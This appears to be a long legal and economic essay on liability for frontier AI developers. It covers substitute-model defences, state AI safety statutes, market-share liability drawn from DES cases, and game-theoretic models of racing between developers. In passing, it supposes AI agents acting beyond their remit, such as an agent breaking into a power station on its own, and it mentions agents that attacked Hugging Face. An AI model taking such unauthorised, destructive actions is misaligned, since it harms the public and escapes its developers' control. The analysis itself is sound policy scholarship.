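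If the victims can't satisfy the but-for test, they could turn to section 27. Both firms released unguarded models, and each release would have led to much the same damage without the other. On a literal reading of the section, both releases could count as causes, as with the two fires. But then B would be liable for a worm that its model didn't write, which a court might find hard to accept. The court could instead treat B's model as a pre-empted cause, like the fire that arrives too late, but A would be liable on either view.

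A would object that B's model was never used, whereas both fires were burning. It could add that its only fault was failing to install safeguards. In a well-known puzzle, a company rents out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hits a pedestrian without trying to brake. Good brakes would not have saved the pedestrian, so the bad ones don't seem to have caused the accident. A could say the same of its missing safeguards, since the criminal would have used B's model instead. The victims' best answer is that A's model wrote the worm, whereas the bad brakes did nothing to propel the car. The case could therefore depend on whether the court sees A as having supplied the means of the attack or as having only omitted a precaution that would not have prevented it.

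Earlier Restatements allowed a looser test, under which the victims might have avoided this argument by claiming that A's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The third Restatement dropped that test, and Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts then adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. In other states that do the same, victims will have to rely on section 27 or on the facts.

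Even if A's carelessness counts as a cause, A could cite *Dillon* to argue that its victims would soon have suffered the same loss anyway, so it should pay them little. But the boy in *Dillon* was already falling, whereas a criminal who has not yet turned to B might never do so. A's argument would be much stronger if the criminal had already launched a second attack with B's model.

*The T.J. Hooper* is also less useful to the victims here. A radio on one tugboat would have protected that tugboat's barges whatever other owners did, whereas A's safeguards might protect nobody as long as B's model has none. A could therefore argue that a reasonable developer wouldn't spend $3 million on safeguards. But some criminals would give up or get caught before they found another model, so safeguards would rarely be useless. A developer also has to decide on safeguards before it knows who will attack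 or which rival models will be available, and a court would judge its care by what it knew then.

### Whether another AI model counts as "elsewhere"

New state laws on frontier AI deal with a similar question. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". So A can leave a risk out of its plan if a library book contains the same instructions, but not if only B's chatbot would provide them.

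The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same words. All three laws define a foundation model as a general-purpose model, trained on a broad set of data, that people can adapt to many tasks. A rival's model therefore doesn't count as "elsewhere" even if it is much smaller than A's.

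SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, was less clear on this point. A version quoted in *My takes on SB 1047* excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources "other than a covered model" or its derivatives. Covered models were roughly the largest and most expensive ones, so a smaller AI model might have counted as another source, a possibility the later laws removed.

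The exclusion also applies only to information. If A's agent breaks into a power station by itself, A can't rely on the exclusion by showing that instructions for doing so were on the internet. But there may be a loophole if somebody gets the instructions from B's chatbot and posts them on a public website, because A could argue that they are now available from a source other than a foundation model.

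These laws suggest that legislators don't regard a rival's equally dangerous model as a reason to ignore a risk. But they define what developers must plan for and report, not who pays damages. Victims can't use the New York or Illinois law to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's. All three leave existing legal remedies unchanged. New York's also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A can therefore still make its argument about B, but the law doesn't settle whether that argument is a good one.

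The penalties would not replace the missing damages. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. In the table, where neither firm has safeguards and courts accept the substitute-model defence, A would still be $2 million better off than if it added them, even if it were certain to pay a $1 million penalty. A legislature could remove the defence directly by stating in a liability statute that the availability of another foundation model does not excuse a careless developer.

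### The same argument about coal

Courts have heard a similar argument about fossil fuels, called market substitution. The argument is that if one company doesn't dig up the coal, another will, so stopping the mine won't reduce carbon emissions.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), a US federal appeals court considered leases for about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management, the agency that leases federal land, had assumed that refusing the leases would not change emissions because other mines would supply just as much coal. The court rejected this assumption as unsupported by evidence and contrary to basic economics, since withholding that much coal would raise its price and lead some power stations to burn less.

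In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company proposing a coal mine in New South Wales, Australia, argued that steelmakers would otherwise buy their coal from new mines elsewhere. Chief Judge Brian Preston was not convinced that they would. He also held that the possibility of somebody else causing the same damage was no reason to approve a mine that would certainly cause it. He refused permission partly for this reason and partly because of the mine's effects on the landscape and nearby residents. Other judges have been more sympathetic to the argument. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal let stand a finding that other coal would replace the output of the proposed Alpha mine.

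These are not tort suits. The American court was reviewing an agency's decision, and the Australian judge was deciding whether to permit a mine. Nobody had to prove that a particular company had caused their injury, so neither case establishes how an American court should apply the but-for test to an AI developer. The burden of proof also differs, because the agency needed evidence for its claim that other mines would make up the difference, whereas in a tort suit the victims would normally have to show that the criminal would not have succeeded with B's model.

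The cases give courts a reason to ask for evidence about substitution instead of assuming that it is complete. But substitution may well be closer to complete for AI than for coal. Other mines have to dig more to replace missing coal, usually at a higher cost, while B can answer one more criminal's questions for almost nothing. If A turns a criminal away, the price of B's model won't rise. He might still give up if it is too hard to find another model that works and won't report him.

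### When one release makes rivals hurry

So far, A has used the rival's behaviour as an excuse. But A can also do harm by causing that behaviour, and the law helps victims much less in that case.

Weil describes a kind of harm that he thinks liability cannot reach. In his example, Meta releases Llama 4 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers learn from it and move closer to the frontier. Under pressure from them, OpenAI hurries, takes less care and releases a system that hurts people. Weil says it is "just not plausible" to hold Meta liable for that harm. But he thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of Llama 4 to build a biological weapon.

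The difference is proximate cause, which limits how far liability extends even when the but-for test is satisfied. The third Restatement calls it "scope of liability", and broadly limits it to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. A standard example is a man who hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks her toe. She wouldn't have been hurt if he had kept the gun, but he is not liable for the broken toe, because giving her the gun was careless only because she might shoot somebody.

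If Meta was careless to release Llama 4 without safeguards, that was because people might misuse it, for example in a terrorist attack. An accident with OpenAI's model is not the kind of harm that made the release careless. The accident's victims could argue instead that the release was careless because it would make other developers hurry. But a court would then have to recognise a duty not to put competitors under pressure, even though almost every successful product does so.

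Other people's decisions also separate the release from the injury. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to let someone else's misuse of a product block liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Experts and developers have warned publicly about the misuse of AI, which makes it easier to foresee. On that test alone, Meta might not escape liability, because it could easily foresee that a rival would hurry. But van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that foreseeability is vague, and that judges sometimes use it to avoid results they think unfair. Some courts have openly relied on policy grounds to protect gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings. So Weil's conclusion is a prediction about what judges would accept, though probably a safe one.

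The victims might lose before the court considered proximate cause, because they would first have to show that Llama 4 helped the Chinese developers substantially, that those developers' progress made OpenAI hurry, and that OpenAI's model would not have hurt anyone otherwise. If each step were 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, all three together would be only about 34 per cent likely, well short of what the victims need to prove.

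OpenAI could not use the pressure from Meta as an excuse, because its own carelessness would still be a but-for cause of the injuries.

Weil suggests that governments may need to regulate open-weight releases directly. But liability has the same gap for closed models. If OpenAI released an impressive model without publishing its parameters, Anthropic might cut short its testing to keep up, and people harmed by Anthropic's model would have no better claim against OpenAI than against Meta in Weil's example. Friedman's shared pool would fill the gap only for disasters too large for Anthropic to pay for.

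A developer therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that rivals would have injured other people. It has a stronger defence if an attacker could have used another model, particularly when several careless firms sell similar models, but victims have plausible replies and a legislature could remove the defence. The effect on rivals' caution is harder to fix, because a developer that makes its competitors hurry would probably owe those competitors' victims nothing, even if everyone agreed that it had made an accident more likely.

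## Dividing damages by market share or by risk created

The victims of a worm written with an AI model may not know whose model the criminal used. Suppose investigators recover the worm but never find the criminal's computer, and any of four equally popular models could have written it. All four developers carelessly left out safeguards, but each can argue that there is only a 25 per cent chance that its model was responsible. Under the more-likely-than-not standard, none of them owes the victims anything.

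The same standard can also make a developer pay too much. If A had 60 per cent of the users, and therefore a 60 per cent chance of being responsible for any given worm, it could lose every case, including those about worms that its rivals' models wrote, and the rivals would never pay. Shavell showed in 1985 that both problems disappear if each firm pays in proportion to the chance that it caused the harm. Over many cases, each firm would then pay for about as much harm as it caused, if courts estimated the chances correctly.

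American courts have tried several versions of this idea, mostly in lawsuits over a single drug.

### A drug with two hundred makers

From 1947 to 1971, American drug companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but the disease took at least ten years to appear. Every company used the same formula, and pharmacists supplied whatever brand they had in stock. By the time the daughters fell ill, few of them could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

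Judith Sindell was one of these daughters, and a trial court dismissed her claim because she could not name the maker. The Supreme Court of California revived it by four votes to three in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The judges started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards another man, who could not prove whose shot hit his eye. The court had held both hunters liable unless one could clear himself. But about 200 companies had made DES and only five were before the court in Sindell's appeal, so the responsible company might well not have been among them.

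The court therefore let her sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each company would pay a fraction of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. One company had already avoided liability because it made no DES until after Sindell was born. A company might pay for another's pills in any one case, but the judges expected each to pay for roughly the damage its own pills did overall.

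The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even if it very probably did not cause the plaintiff's illness. This is a serious objection about fairness in a single case, but it matters less for deterrence, which depends on the total a company expects to pay.

Sindell also argued that the companies were jointly responsible because they had relied on one another's tests and marketing. The court replied that firms in most industries copy one another, and that her argument would make almost any manufacturer liable for its whole industry's defective products. AI developers could give the same answer, but they might be more exposed to liability if they cooperated formally. In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal court in New York was prepared to treat six makers of blasting caps as jointly controlling a danger, partly because they had left some safety work to their trade association.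 The Californian court distinguished that case because there were far more drug companies and Sindell had not claimed that they delegated safety work in this way. A handful of AI developers with a joint body for testing models would look more like the blasting-cap makers. An agreement to slow down together could therefore give victims a new argument for suing its members over one another's models.

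### Four ways to split the bill

Other states changed the Californian rule in ways that affect both what victims recover and what firms have an incentive to do.

| State | How the court sets each maker's share | Can a maker escape by proving that it was not the source? | Can the makers in court have to cover absent ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Share of sales | Yes | No |
| New York | Share of national sales | No | No |
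| Wisconsin | Jury's view of the risk each created | Yes | Yes |
| Washington | Equal shares, unless a maker proves that its own was smaller | Yes | Yes, if they cannot prove their own shares |

When the New York Court of Appeals decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), nearly 500 similar suits were pending in the state. The court calculated market shares from national sales because litigants in California had tried for years to reconstruct smaller markets and failed. More surprisingly, it held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay even if it could prove that a plaintiff's mother had taken another company's pills. The judges were holding each company liable for the risk it had created for the public at large, and they thought it would be a windfall for a company to escape liability because its pill had a recognizable shape.

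In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), Wisconsin's highest court doubted that anyone could work out market shares fairly from the surviving records. It told juries to consider how much each company had contributed to the risk, an approach lawyers call risk-contribution liability. Besides a company's sales, a jury can consider whether it tested the drug, warned doctors, led the industry or followed it, and kept selling after it should have known of the danger. The New York Court of Appeals called this "the most refined approach", but feared that juries would have to assess scores of companies afresh in hundreds of cases and would reach inconsistent results. An AI case would probably have far fewer defendants, so this objection would carry less weight.

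Wisconsin's judges would not allow punitive damages against companies that a victim could not connect to her own injury. Other courts might well agree. If they did, Weil's proposal, which relies on punitive damages to make near misses expensive for developers, would do little about near misses that nobody could trace to a particular developer.

Some courts refused to create a new rule. Missouri's highest court denied a remedy to DES victims who could not identify the drug's maker, and Iowa's said any change should come from the legislature.

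### Lead paint, petrol and guns

Plaintiffs soon tried to extend these rules to other products. Steven Thomas, who had suffered lead poisoning as a child, sued the makers of the white lead pigment in old house paint. The pigment came in three chemical forms, and he could not show which form had poisoned him or who had made it. In *Thomas ex rel Gramling v Mallett* (2005), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let him use risk contribution anyway. The majority reasoned that products could be interchangeable without being chemically identical, because the lead did the damage in each form.

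According to an account published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, the makers argued that their pigments varied widely and that paint companies decided how much to use. They also said that lead poisoning is not a "signature injury", one that points to a particular cause, because lead comes from many sources. The dissent in the Wisconsin Supreme Court warned that a maker's liability might be "wholly out of proportion" to its culpability, and added that no other state had imposed collective liability for lead paint on similar facts.

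About 170 suits followed, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021). Three went to trial together in 2019 and ended in a $6 million judgment against three companies. In *Burton v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed that judgment, cleared one company and ordered a new trial for the other two. The Wisconsin Legislature had meanwhile passed a statute that largely confines risk contribution to chemically and physically identical products, a test that would be hard to apply to software.

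New Hampshire's courts, by contrast, divided damages by market share in a case about MTBE, a petrol additive that had polluted the state's groundwater. Petrol from different refineries mixes in pipelines and storage tanks, so nobody could tell whose additive had reached which well. In 2013 a jury put the total damages at about $817 million and ExxonMobil's market share at 28.94 per cent, so the company owed about $236 million. The state's highest court upheld the award two years later. This is probably the best evidence that a market-share rule can produce damages large enough for a big company to notice.

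In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the New York court that had decided *Hymowitz* refused to divide damages among handgun manufacturers by market share. Relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns had accused the manufacturers of careless marketing. The court noted that guns are not identical and that investigators can often identify the maker. The manufacturers had also marketed their guns in different ways, so a company's share of sales did not reflect how much it had contributed to the illegal trade. The last reason is the most likely to trouble a court in an AI case.

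### What a careful developer saves

Suppose four developers each have 25 per cent of sales. Each of their models does $200 million of harm a year, and nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. One developer, A, could halve the harm its own model does by spending $40 million on safeguards. The table shows what A would owe under strict liability.

| How the law divides damages | A owes without safeguards | A owes with safeguards | A saves |
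|---|---|---|---|
| Victims must identify the developer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| By share of sales | $200m | $175m | $25m |
| By share of risk created | $200m | $100m | $100m |

The safeguards would cost A $40 million and prevent $100 million of harm. If the law divides damages by sales, A pays a quarter of the total with or without them. The safeguards would therefore save A only $25 million and its three rivals the other $75 million, so A does not adopt them. If A's share instead falls in line with the risk it creates, the safeguards would save A the whole $100 million, just as they would if victims could always identify the right developer.

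In a race, A's disadvantage would be larger than $25 million. If A added the safeguards under the sales rule, it would owe the same damages as each of its careless rivals but would have spent $40 million more, which is the same disadvantage it would face with no liability at all. The case for liability as a remedy for racing depends on careless firms paying more than careful ones, and a pure sales rule removes that difference. When damages follow risk, A finishes $60 million ahead of where it started and its rivals gain nothing.

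A sales rule does discourage selling too much. If A sold half as many subscriptions and did half as much harm, it would owe about half the damages. So strict liability with damages divided by sales has roughly the opposite effect to negligence, which encourages care but does little to limit how much business a firm does. The sales rule might make a developer hesitate before giving a dangerous model to a hundred million people, but would give it little reason to make the model safer first.

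Under a negligence rule, if a court treats the $40 million of safeguards as reasonable care and can tell which developers have them, A owes nothing once it adds them and saves $200 million even under a sales rule. Dividing the damages then barely weakens deterrence, except for precautions beyond what courts require. This matches Shavell's finding about firms that contribute to a single loss, but it assumes that the firms can pay, the condition that Kornhauser and Revesz stressed.

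The number of competitors also affects how much a firm saves by preventing harm. A drug company with one two-hundredth of the market would have saved only $500,000 in damages by preventing $100 million of harm. Frontier AI has far fewer firms, so each would save more. But a developer with a quarter of sales would still reject any safeguard that cost more than a quarter of the harm it prevented.

### Who has a reason to keep records

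The DES companies could not tell, decades later, whose pills a particular woman had taken. But AI developers can decide now whether to log what their models do, and the rule for dividing damages affects that decision.

Suppose A has added its safeguards, so its model does $100 million of harm while its rivals' models do a combined $600 million. Without logs, A owes a quarter of the total under a sales rule, or $175 million. Now suppose A keeps logs that show whether its model was involved in each attack. In California, A would pay in full for the $100 million and could use the logs to avoid liability for the rest, so it would owe $75 million less than without them. In New York, A's victims could use the logs to claim the full $100 million, but A could not use them to avoid paying its quarter of the other $600 million. It would owe $250 million, $75 million more than without logs.

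New York's rule made sense for pills that companies had sold decades earlier, because by then no rule could have improved the records. The same rule could encourage AI developers to keep their systems untraceable.

California's rule has a flaw too, because it gives the most dangerous developers a reason not to keep logs. If A's model did $300 million of harm and each rival's did $200 million, A would owe $225 million without logs and $300 million with them. The safest developers would still keep logs. Lawmakers could require everyone to keep them, or have courts presume that a developer without them caused the harm. The judges in *Sindell* accepted that the drug companies were not to blame for the missing evidence, but a developer that deletes its logs would have a much weaker excuse. However, keeping everybody's conversations for years would put privacy at risk.

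Kierans and colleagues say developers' secrecy makes it hard to establish liability, and point to aviation as a model. Aviation software must meet standards that require documentation and traceability from design onwards. Those records mainly cover how engineers built and tested a system, so they could help victims prove carelessness. Identifying which company's model wrote a worm would also require records of how the models were used.

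### When nobody could tell which model did it

Most of the AI accidents discussed so far would not need any of these rules. Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, and a hospital knows whose agent it bought. The developer is hard to identify mainly when someone misuses a model and hides the evidence, or when a product switches between several companies' models without recording which one it used.

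Using several models doesn't always create the DES problem. If a criminal finds a weakness with A's model, writes the worm with B's, and could not have succeeded without both, each model is a cause of the loss. A court can then divide the damages under the ordinary rules for multiple wrongdoers, without using market shares. Market shares are useful when one of the models did the harm and nobody knows which.

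Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model, raises a different problem. Suppose developer C distils its model from either A's or B's, and C's model helps a criminal. The victims know that C's model was involved and can sue C. They might also want to sue the company whose model C copied, particularly if C has no money. But even if they could identify that company, they would have to show that it was careless to let C copy its model and that its liability should extend to what C's model later did. Dividing the damages between A and B would not settle either question.

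A more common difficulty is that victims may be unable to prove that AI was involved. A stolen password doesn't point to a language model, because people steal passwords without one, whereas the rare cancer that Sindell feared pointed strongly to DES. Under all of the market-share rules, the victim must first show what type of product caused the injury. Risk contribution then shifts the burden to the manufacturer to show that its own product was not the cause, as the federal trial court that heard the lead-paint cases explains in *Burton v. American Cyanamid Co et al*.

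If there is a 40 per cent chance that a criminal used any AI model, the victims lose before the court reaches the question of shares. If the chance is 60 per cent, they win, and developers pay for the whole loss in every such case, including the 40 per cent in which nobody used AI. Shavell's solution would reduce the damages by 40 per cent. The DES courts did not need to do that, because the drug was usually the obvious likely cause of the harm.

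### Whether models are similar enough, and what to measure

A victim can use risk contribution only if the product is fungible, meaning that one maker's version is interchangeable with another's, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin in *Burton v. American Cyanamid Co*. Two pills with the same formula are equally dangerous, but two language models that write code equally well can pose different risks if one refuses to write worms and the other does not. Under the reasoning in *Hamilton*, a court would probably refuse to treat such models as interchangeable.

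Developers could find this argument awkward to make, however. A developer that says the criminal could have used a rival's model instead is claiming that the models were interchangeable for that purpose. It would struggle to convince the same court that they are too different for the damages to be shared. Both claims can be true only if the models differ in some way that did not matter to the criminal.

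If a court or legislature accepted a sharing rule for AI, it would have to choose what to measure. Revenue would be easy to find in company accounts, but it would leave out free models and include every harmless business contract. Computing power measures the effort that went into training a model, but is a poor guide to how many people use it or how well the developer guards it. The number of users is closer to what the DES courts counted, but it doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

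A better measure would combine use with the results of safety tests. Suppose a model from one of three developers wrote a worm that did $400 million of damage. Independent testers have tried to get each developer's model to write similar worms, and the table shows how often they succeeded.

| | Share of users | Tests in which the model helped | Owes by share of users | Owes by users and test results |
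|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | $200m | $100m |
| B | 25% | 8% | $100m | $200m |
| C | 25% | 4% | $100m | $100m |

A pays the most if the court divides damages by number of users alone, but B pays the most if the court also considers the test results, because B's model is four times as likely as A's to help. A developer could then reduce its share by adding safeguards, which it could not do under the sales rule.

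This method works only as well as the tests do. A developer might train its model to refuse the testers' questions and little else. Closing suspicious accounts might prevent more crime than any change to the model, but it wouldn't improve the test results, so a developer that did it would receive only part of the benefit. Testers would also need access to the version available at the time of the attack, which might be several updates old. Wisconsin's approach addresses some of these problems, since a jury can hear about precautions that no formula includes, but developers would find it harder to predict what they would owe.

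Judges may not be able to make these changes alone. *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley* examines the questions that *Hymowitz* raises about the limits of judicial power, including who has standing to sue in federal court. Standing normally requires an injury that the plaintiff can trace to the defendant, which would be hard to show if the defendant could prove that its product was not involved. The New York judges called DES "a singular case" and stressed that the state's legislature had deliberately revived old claims. A statute written for AI would be a safer basis for a sharing rule than an analogy with DES.

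Some of the best-known proposals for AI liability would not settle which developer should pay. Trout wants the law to make developers exclusively liable for certain catastrophes, so that victims would not have to sue the businesses that used the model, and to remove most of the developers' defences. He takes this from nuclear power, where it is clear which reactor leaked. His approach would make the developer pay rather than its customer, but it would not identify the developer responsible. Friedman's shared pool would not do so either.

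If victims could have identified the developer, dividing damages by sales would cut A's reward for preventing $100 million of harm from $100 million to $25 million, so using the rule for traceable harm would be a mistake. Even a crude division is an improvement if they could not, because A would otherwise have had no reward for preventing the harm. Dividing damages by risk could in principle restore the whole incentive, but it would require a reliable measure of how dangerous each model was, which the DES courts never had to produce. Requiring developers to keep usable records would probably do more for deterrence than any formula, because fewer cases would then need one.

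## Whether the prize for winning outweighs expected liability

Suppose courts overcome all these difficulties, so that a developer always pays for the harm its own model does. It might still race, because the prize for winning could be worth more than the damages it expects to pay. Whether it is depends on how big the prize is, how much slowing down reduces the developer's chance of winning, and how much slowing down reduces the danger. Economists who study such races mostly have to assume these numbers, but their analyses show which ones matter.

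### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

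In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on what they call enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when the maximum capability is 2. At that value, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

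| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely in these examples. Knowledge does too, which is more surprising. If every team knows where it stands, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that sees a rival close behind therefore drops most of its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing has no such moment of panic. (More teams can occasionally help. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.)

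The model has no courts, but one can easily add a fine that the winner pays if its AI causes a disaster. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, a fine worth as much as the prize would cut the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. A fine worth one and a half times the prize would make every team choose complete safety. Liability works well here because a careless winner would very probably cause a disaster and have to pay. If the chance of a disaster is only a per cent or two, the fine has to be many times larger than the prize to deter carelessness.

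### Two firms and a trillion-dollar prize

Suppose firms A and B compete for a $1 trillion prize, and each can race or go slowly. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A slow firm has only a 30 per cent chance against one that races. The winner's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe if the winner raced, and a 0.5 per cent chance if it went slowly. The winner is strictly liable and somehow pays in full.

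A firm that races and wins therefore gains $1 trillion but expects to pay $200 billion in damages. It has a 70 per cent chance of winning against a slow rival, so its expected payoff is 70 per cent of $800 billion, or $560 billion. The table gives the other payoffs, calculated the same way.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | $475bn each | A gets $285bn, B gets $560bn |
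| **A races** | A gets $560bn, B gets $285bn | $400bn each |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each expects $400 billion, although each would expect $475 billion if both went slowly. Liability for the entire harm does not stop the race, even with perfect courts and no limit on what the winner can pay.

Liability does make the race easier to stop by agreement. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help competitors cooperate: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a small gain from cheating, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. Without liability, A and B would gain nothing by slowing down together, and either could gain $200 billion by cheating. With full liability, each would gain $75 billion by slowing down together and only $85 billion by cheating. A firm that slowed down alone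 would lose $115 billion instead of $200 billion.

### How large the damages would have to be

The next table shows how much better off A is if it races, depending on what the winner would really pay after a catastrophe.

| Damages the winner would pay | A's gain from racing if B goes slowly | A's gain from racing if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200bn | $200bn |
| $1tn | $188.5bn | $191.5bn |
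| $10tn | $85bn | $115bn |
| About $17.4tn | $0 | $52bn |
| About $23.5tn | –$70bn | $0 |

When damages are between about $17.4 trillion and $23.5 trillion, each firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, so both racing and both going slowly are stable outcomes. In this range, a simple promise might be enough to slow both firms down, since neither would want to break it as long as it trusted the other. Above about $23.5 trillion, going slowly is better whatever the rival does.

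These sums are 1.7 and 2.4 times the harm, so compensating the victims would not be enough. Punitive damages could make up the difference if the winner had the money, but it would probably have far less than $17 trillion. If a court could collect at most $1 trillion, which is everything the winner gained from the prize, liability would have only a tenth of its full effect. Racing would still be worth about $190 billion more than going slowly, however large the award.

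A negligence rule helps a little. If courts treated going slowly as reasonable care, a developer that went slowly and still won would owe nothing, and the thresholds would fall to about $14.3 trillion and $20 trillion. However, courts rarely find a firm negligent for failing to wait.

Friedman's shared residual liability is supposed to cover damages beyond what one firm can pay, but in this example it can strengthen the incentive to race. Suppose the winner pays the first $1 trillion and its rival owes the other $9 trillion. If B races, A's gain from racing rises to $227.5 billion, more than with no liability, because losing to a reckless rival could leave A with a $9 trillion bill. The example leaves out the inspections that Friedman hopes his scheme would encourage, and no developer could pay $9 trillion.

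The thresholds depend heavily on the prize. If the prize were worth less than $425 billion, full liability for the $10 trillion catastrophe would make going slowly the better choice whatever the rival did. Full liability would also be enough with a $1 trillion prize if a slow firm had a 42 per cent chance of beating a racing rival, instead of 30 per cent. Whether liability can stop this race therefore depends largely on how much being careful lowers a developer's chance of winning.

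### Charging a firm for more than it adds

The game also shows how much of one firm's restraint a rival would undo.

If both firms race, the expected harm to society is $200 billion, and each firm expects to pay half of it. Now suppose A slows down while B keeps racing.

| | Both race | A goes slowly, B races | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected liability | $100bn | $15bn | –$85bn |
| B's expected liability | $100bn | $140bn | +$40bn |
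| Expected harm to society | $200bn | $155bn | –$45bn |

If A doesn't race, it saves $85 billion in expected liability, but society's expected harm falls by only $45 billion because B is more likely to win, with a more dangerous system. A's expected liability from racing is therefore nearly twice the expected harm its racing adds. If courts held A liable only for that added harm, its gain from racing would rise from $115 billion to $155 billion. Accepting "a rival would have done it anyway" as a defence would move the law in that direction.

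A races despite this overcharge because racing adds $200 billion to its expected winnings. That gain comes entirely from B's expected winnings, since somebody wins the $1 trillion prize in every case. Ordinary damages make A pay for harm to the public but not for B's loss.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes of racing. In Gan's model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe wipes out all three. When they race, each devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to capability. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance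 of catastrophe during that time. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates.

A racing developer in this model counts only a third of the danger it creates, because its rivals bear the rest. Gan calculates what would happen if each developer had to count all of it, which is the closest the model comes to full liability. The risk would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. If the risk from racing were 25 per cent instead, it would fall to about 8 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent under a common rule. Counting all the danger would therefore achieve three-fifths of the reduction a common rule achieves in the first case and four-fifths in the second. The remaining shortfall is due to competition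 for the prize.

That danger includes only the developers' own losses, so damages for harm to the public would slow them further if anyone could collect. But a catastrophe that wiped out all three developers would leave nobody to pay. The model also can't show that real developers race because of the prize, because Gan assumed how fast they race and then chose how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning so that the model would produce that speed.

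The claim that restraint by one developer is pointless is false in both Gan's model and the two-firm game, though neither was built to test it. If one developer in Gan's model slows down alone to its speed under the common rule, its rivals also slow down, though much less, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If only A slows down in the two-firm game, it achieves 30 per cent of the reduction in harm that both firms could achieve together.

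Gan also finds that safer technology can speed up a race. If all three developers raise the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, each also raises the share used for capability from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all that remains. The risk falls only to about 54 per cent, while the same safety share under a common rule would reduce it to 4 per cent. Liability that rewarded developers for adding safeguards could also speed up a race if it did nothing to discourage speed.

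### Making the prize smaller

Another approach is to make winning less valuable, since competition for the prize drives much of the race. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Suppose every team knows all the capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the teams have promised half of the prize to good causes and value money given away at 60 per cent of money they keep. Bova and colleagues' formula implies that the leader raises its safety level to 0.8. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64, even though it gives away half the prize, because a disaster that destroys everything is much less likely. The losing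 teams' expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.24. Firms might therefore sign such a clause out of self-interest, and Bova and colleagues find that they have most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous.

In Bova and colleagues' model, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a single holdout could block it. The winner also has to keep its promise, and they acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If so, it could also avoid paying damages.

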